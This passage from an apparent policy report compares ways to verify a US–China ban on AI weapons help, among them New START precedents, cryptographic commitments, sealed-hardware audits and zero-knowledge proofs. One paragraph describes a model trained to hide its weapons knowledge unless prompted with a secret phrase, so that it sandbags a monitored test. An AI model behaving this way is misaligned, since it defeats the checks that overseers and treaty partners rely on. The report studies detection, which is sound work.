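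The two sides agreed to exchange data on an equal number of launches, at most five a year. They set the number each year after reviewing the previous year's launches, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. Under the *New START Annex on Telemetry*, it could hide the signals of any launch it did not intend to share.

The two countries shared little in practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported that for 2012 they agreed to exchange data on one launch each. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal argued that Russia would probably choose a test of an ageing missile over one of the new types it was developing. That is a fair criticism of the exchange as a source of evidence, because a state that picks its own examples will pick the ones that reveal least. It is less damaging to the treaty, which relied on inspections, satellites and notifications to check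 the limits.

A ban on AI help with weapons would be harder to model on New START. It would limit what a model can do, as START I limited what a missile could lift, so test results would be the main evidence of compliance. If each government could choose one model a year to report on, it could pick an obsolete chatbot and leave its strongest model unreported. The agreement would have to cover every model above some level of capability, including those whose results reveal the most.

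### How the exchange ended

Russia suspended its participation in New START in early 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine before Russia would return, and wanted France and the United Kingdom included in arms control talks. Russia stopped sending telemetry along with its other data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. The State Department said in a 1 June statement that it had stopped providing telemetry, Inside Defense reported.

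New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the US and Russian nuclear arsenals and no negotiations under way to replace them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Twelve days later, a senior State Department official denied that the two countries had even an informal agreement to keep observing the limits (RFE/RL's *New START*).

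The telemetry exchange ended because of a war in Europe, not because of anything the telemetry had revealed. A dispute over Taiwan or trade could end an exchange of AI test results just as suddenly, and neither side could take back what it had already shared. The Congressional Research Service noted that the START I data would stay useful for as long as the missiles remained in service. Expert-written weapons tasks would also stay useful to a rival after an exchange ended.

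## Ways to disclose less while keeping results checkable

Neither state can take back what it has shared, so both have reason to share only what the other needs to check the ban. Some methods need only a rule about what to report and when. Others use cryptography or special hardware to confirm a result without revealing the details.

### Coarse labels

A developer discloses least by reporting only which side of an agreed line a model falls on, without its scores or its distance from the line. AI companies already publish labels like this. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not reach "CB-2", the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Because there are three possible labels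 (below CB-1, CB-1 and CB-2), a rival learns at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits from the result, and less if it expected that result.

A checker would most like to see the margin. Anthropic had put Mythos 5 in the same band in June, but called that decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The label doesn't show this doubt, and it can also mean different things. In July Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which could equally describe a precaution or a measurement.

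A checker can't easily reproduce such a label either. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on people working with the model and judging its strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance. Another government's experts could honestly judge the same conversations differently.

Labels also leak more with repetition, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the range in which a score might lie. In the invented hacking test, the model took over 14 of 100 networks. A rival could find this out almost exactly with five questions:

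| Question | Answer | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50? | No | 0 to 50 |
| More than 25? | No | 0 to 25 |
| More than 12? | Yes | 13 to 25 |
| More than 18? | No | 13 to 18 |
| More than 15? | No | 13 to 15 |

In general, n yes-or-no answers narrow a score on a 100-point scale to a range of about 100 / 2ⁿ points, so five answers leave about 3 points. The first three narrow it to 13 points, about as wide as the margin of error around a score of 14, so the last two reveal little more about the model's true ability.

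A rival could probe the score less openly by asking whether the model passes with one attempt per network, then with ten, then with a larger token budget. It could also ask the same question about every new version, and the date of the first failure would show how fast the developer is progressing.

The two states could prevent much of this by writing the thresholds into the agreement. With five evenly spaced thresholds, the rival would learn only which of six bands a score falls in, each about 17 points wide, because it couldn't choose its next question after hearing the last answer. The states could also limit the number of answers per year, as New START limited telemetry exchanges to five launches. Neither rule would make the label better evidence of compliance.

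### Delay until after release

A state could instead wait some months after releasing a model before handing over the full report. By then the rival can test the public version itself, and the scores describe a model that is no longer the newest. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about 2.4-fold in six months (2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4). A rival reading a six-month-old report would still have to guess how much the state's newer models had improved.

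If a report is published six months after a model's release, the rival can compare it with the public model's behaviour, though only with safeguards on if the weights are private. But if the report shows a breach, the public will already have had six months of forbidden help. No report would ever be due on a model that a military agency never releases. Delay also does little to protect weapons tasks written by experts.

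Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, say that checking AI-enabled weapons even years afterwards might deter some misuse, but that other states might trust a system with long delays much less. They also suggest an escrow for secret algorithms, under which a state registers an algorithm now and must publish it after a few years, or sooner if it uses the algorithm to train a very large model. The same rule might suit elicitation methods, many of which lose their value quickly.

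### Methods without results

The two governments could exchange only testing methods, as Bessent has proposed. Their models' scores would stay hidden, and neither side could check the other's compliance from the exchange alone. However, each side could apply the methods to any model it can access, which for the United States includes the open-weight Chinese models.

Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols fairly safe because the protocols mostly contain what all parties already know. As an example of the leading country sharing more than that, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Explaining a grading rule for a virology exam is similarly safe, unlike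 explaining an elicitation method.

Talks can reveal information even when no test results are shared. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were arguing for the talks, but the same prospect could lead Beijing to send diplomats who know very little.

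### A joint test with a public scaffold

The two states could also build a test together, run it on their own models with the same public scaffold, and exchange the scores. Each side would keep its own scaffold and prompts private. Both could read the test code and try it on public models, and the results would be comparable because the tasks and settings were the same.

The joint work has some precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists collaborated on ways to verify nuclear tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test using software from two of its members, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can share such software without sharing the methods that bring out a model's best performance.

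Leaving out those methods is also the test's main weakness. In the invented example, the model took over 4 networks with a public scaffold and 14 with a private one. The two states could compensate by lowering the limit. If private scaffolds raise scores 3.5-fold, a limit of 20 networks becomes about 6 with the public scaffold. But each state would have to know how much the other's private scaffold raises scores, which the arrangement is meant to keep secret, and that figure would change with every new scaffold.

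Both sides can train their models on test tasks they write jointly. Harack and colleagues recommend making the software open and keeping at least some of the test content secret, which means each state has to trust that the other's hidden tasks are fair. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for flaws that a partner could plant to fake a pass.

### Cryptographic commitments

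A cryptographic commitment lets a state lock in a result now and reveal it later. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string.

The state writes its test report, publishes the report's fingerprint and keeps the report private. If the other side later challenges the report, the state hands it over, and the other side computes the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, nobody has altered the report since the state published the fingerprint.

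If the result is short, such as a whole-number score out of 100, a rival could quickly compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. To prevent this, the state adds a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and reveals the number only when it reveals the report.

A state can also commit to a report in pieces. It computes a fingerprint for each item, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one string remains. To reveal one of the 28 items in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard while keeping the other 27 secret, the state would hand over that item and five other fingerprints, which are enough to recompute the final string.

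This makes spot checks possible. If a state commits to 20 reports a year, three of them false, and the other side may open five at random, it has about a 60% chance of opening at least one false report, while 15 reports stay closed. Opening a false report exposes it only if it contains evidence of the falsehood, such as a transcript that doesn't match the score.

A commitment prevents a state from changing its report later but does not show that the report is true. A state could also commit to two contradictory reports on the same model and open whichever suits it, so the agreement would have to allow only one commitment per model and test. If challenged, the state could refuse to open the report, which would be as ambiguous as refusing an inspection.

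### Tests inside sealed hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, which can run a program in isolation and encrypt its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and confirm which program is running.

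Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model when the developer and the tester don't trust each other. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The tester encrypts the test code and questions, and the developer encrypts the model's weights, so that only the sealed program can open them.
2. The sealed program runs the test on the model.
3. It releases one overall score and nothing else.
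4. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and the program posts the statement in a public log.

The developer can't train on the questions because it never sees them, and the tester doesn't get access to the weights. Both can still check that this model got this score on this test. They can verify much more than they could from a "pass" alone, with little extra disclosure.

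The prototype ran only a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Schnabl and colleagues compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The sealed version produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of that gap comes from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Sealing the program accounts for a factor of about 2.2, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with the same protection could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

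UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated corporate network. Generating all of them at the prototype's speed would take more than 20 months, so the method suits question sets much better than long hacking tasks. The model also had to fit on one GPU, because the protection didn't extend across several when Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper.

Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer, which was Amazon in the prototype. Beijing has little reason to trust an American chip with its best model, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Running the test on chips from several manufacturers would make the score harder to fake, because a forger would have to break all of them, but it would also make the secrets easier to steal, because a thief would have to break only one.

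### The Oxford Martin plan for confidential checking

Harack and colleagues describe a larger system for two states that don't trust each other. They assume that neither state can rely on hardware the other holds, because a capable state with unrestricted physical access can undermine any protection built into a chip. The two states would therefore jointly build and guard a data centre in a neutral country.

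Each state would keep running its AI models in its own data centres, which the other side would have inspected. Hardware there would produce a stream of commitments covering the models, code and data. This hardware could be existing chips with confidential computing, which Schnabl and colleagues used, or new equipment on the network cables that fingerprints all traffic. To check compliance, a state would send the real files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. The computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, run the other side's secret tests on them, and release only the results.

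The neutral data centre is still a plan, and Harack and colleagues aren't certain that anyone can build it. They write that "no existing system is known to accomplish this goal". They estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Few institutions, if any, could currently keep the most capable intelligence agencies out of such a building.

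The system's answers can also leak information. Under cover of a weapons check, a government could test whether the rival's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn something about the rival's military. The rival would therefore want to read the test code first and refuse anything suspicious, but it could then prepare a model that passes. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral experts could inspect the secret tests, or that both sides could run public "tests of tests" on them, but they leave the problem open.

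One advantage of sealed hardware over a joint test is that a state could run its private scaffold on the rival's model without showing it to anyone, which could keep a strong elicitation method secret. The rival would have to let code it can't read handle its most valuable model. It might agree if the only output were a pass or fail. The scheme also doesn't cover models that use outside tools such as the internet, so any hacking test would have to bring the whole simulated network inside the sealed environment.

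### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the model with a published fingerprint scored 14 on a particular test. The checker learns the fingerprint and the score, but not the weights. Unlike with sealed hardware, the checker doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, because it can verify the proof on its own computer.

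The difficulty is the amount of computing. South and colleagues generated proofs for AI models in 2024, but Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than sealed hardware. Proofs have since become much faster:

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run |
| DeepProve, 2026 test | GPT-2 Large, with 16 tokens | 526 seconds, without a GPU |
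| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens |

The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the DeepProve time from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The other two come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents the system of that name. FlashProve is Anthropic's, so its figures here are a competitor's summary. FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for any one token, which makes the proof much easier than the model's size suggests.

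Other work in 2025 and 2026 covered a wider range of models and made the proofs smaller. *ZKTorch* (2025) produced proofs for every model in a standard industry benchmark for small devices, using a single server. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into parts and produces a proof of about 3.5 kilobytes for each, however large the part is, so a rival can't use proof size to estimate the model's dimensions. *Towards Verifiable AI* requires less computation. The developer commits to everything the model computed, which took about 6 milliseconds, and then opens one path through the network for inspection. This shows the checker some of the weights, so the method is poorly suited to a secret frontier model.

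According to Solberg, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. Proving the answers to a 100-question exam, each of that length, would cost $6.40 and take less than three hours. A hacking attempt of 50 million tokens, cut into pieces of 4,096 tokens, would need about 12,200 proofs, which would cost around $780 and take 13 days on one GPU. The true cost would probably be higher, because a model deep into an attack has to keep far more text in context than the 16,384 tokens in Sable's longest test.

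Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Two hacking attempts of that length would take more than 20,000 proofs. Sable is meant for open-weight models, which a rival can already download and test for itself. FlashProve hides the weights, so it is more relevant to the strongest American models. But Solberg reports that it has handled only 1,024 tokens at a time and that by default each proof checks a single token of the model's answer.

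Also, the proofs apply to a converted model rather than the original. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that varies between machines, so Sable replaces it with exact whole-number arithmetic. On one standard text collection, the converted Qwen2.5 predicted the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Two newer Qwen models lost less than two points on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so conversion need not reduce performance much, but a state that wanted a low score could choose a conversion that reduced it more.

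### The wrong model and weak elicitation

A signed or proven score applies to the model whose fingerprint the state published. It does not prove that this is the state's strongest model, or the one its customers use. Schnabl and colleagues partly address the second problem. In their design, a company also serves the model to the public from sealed hardware, and each user gets a signed statement that the model answering is the one that was tested. For secret models, the Oxford Martin plan would cover everything that runs in declared data centres, and the other side would have to use satellites, electricity data and spies to look for undeclared centres.

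A model trained not to reveal its weapons knowledge unless prompted with a secret phrase would score low on a test monitored by a sealed chip, and the chip's signature on that score would be genuine. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled inspectors with complete access would catch this without extensive experiments. One such experiment would use the state's training code to train smaller models on trustworthy data and check whether the large model is suspiciously weak by comparison.

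Elicitation is just as hard to certify. A sealed chip can show that the testers allowed 50 million tokens and ten attempts, but not whether a better prompt or further training would have raised the score. Harack and colleagues treat every test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, partly because users keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. A cryptographic proof of a low score therefore shows only that one elicitation method failed to get a higher score.

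| Option | Leakage | Value for checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse label with fixed thresholds | Very low, but grows with every extra question | Almost none alone | A cheater reports the same label |
| Full report after release | Moderate, and high if it includes expert tasks | Fairly high for released models | Arrives late and omits secret models |
| Methods only | Low, unless they include elicitation | None without access to the models | No results to check |
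| Joint test, public scaffold | Moderate: directly comparable scores | Moderate | Understates what a model can do |
| Commitment with spot checks | Very low until a report is opened | Moderate, as a deterrent | The original report may be false |
| Sealed hardware | Low for each answer | High for the score itself | Trust in the chip maker; shown only on a small model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Very low if it hides the weights | High for the score itself | Too slow for long tasks; covers a converted model |
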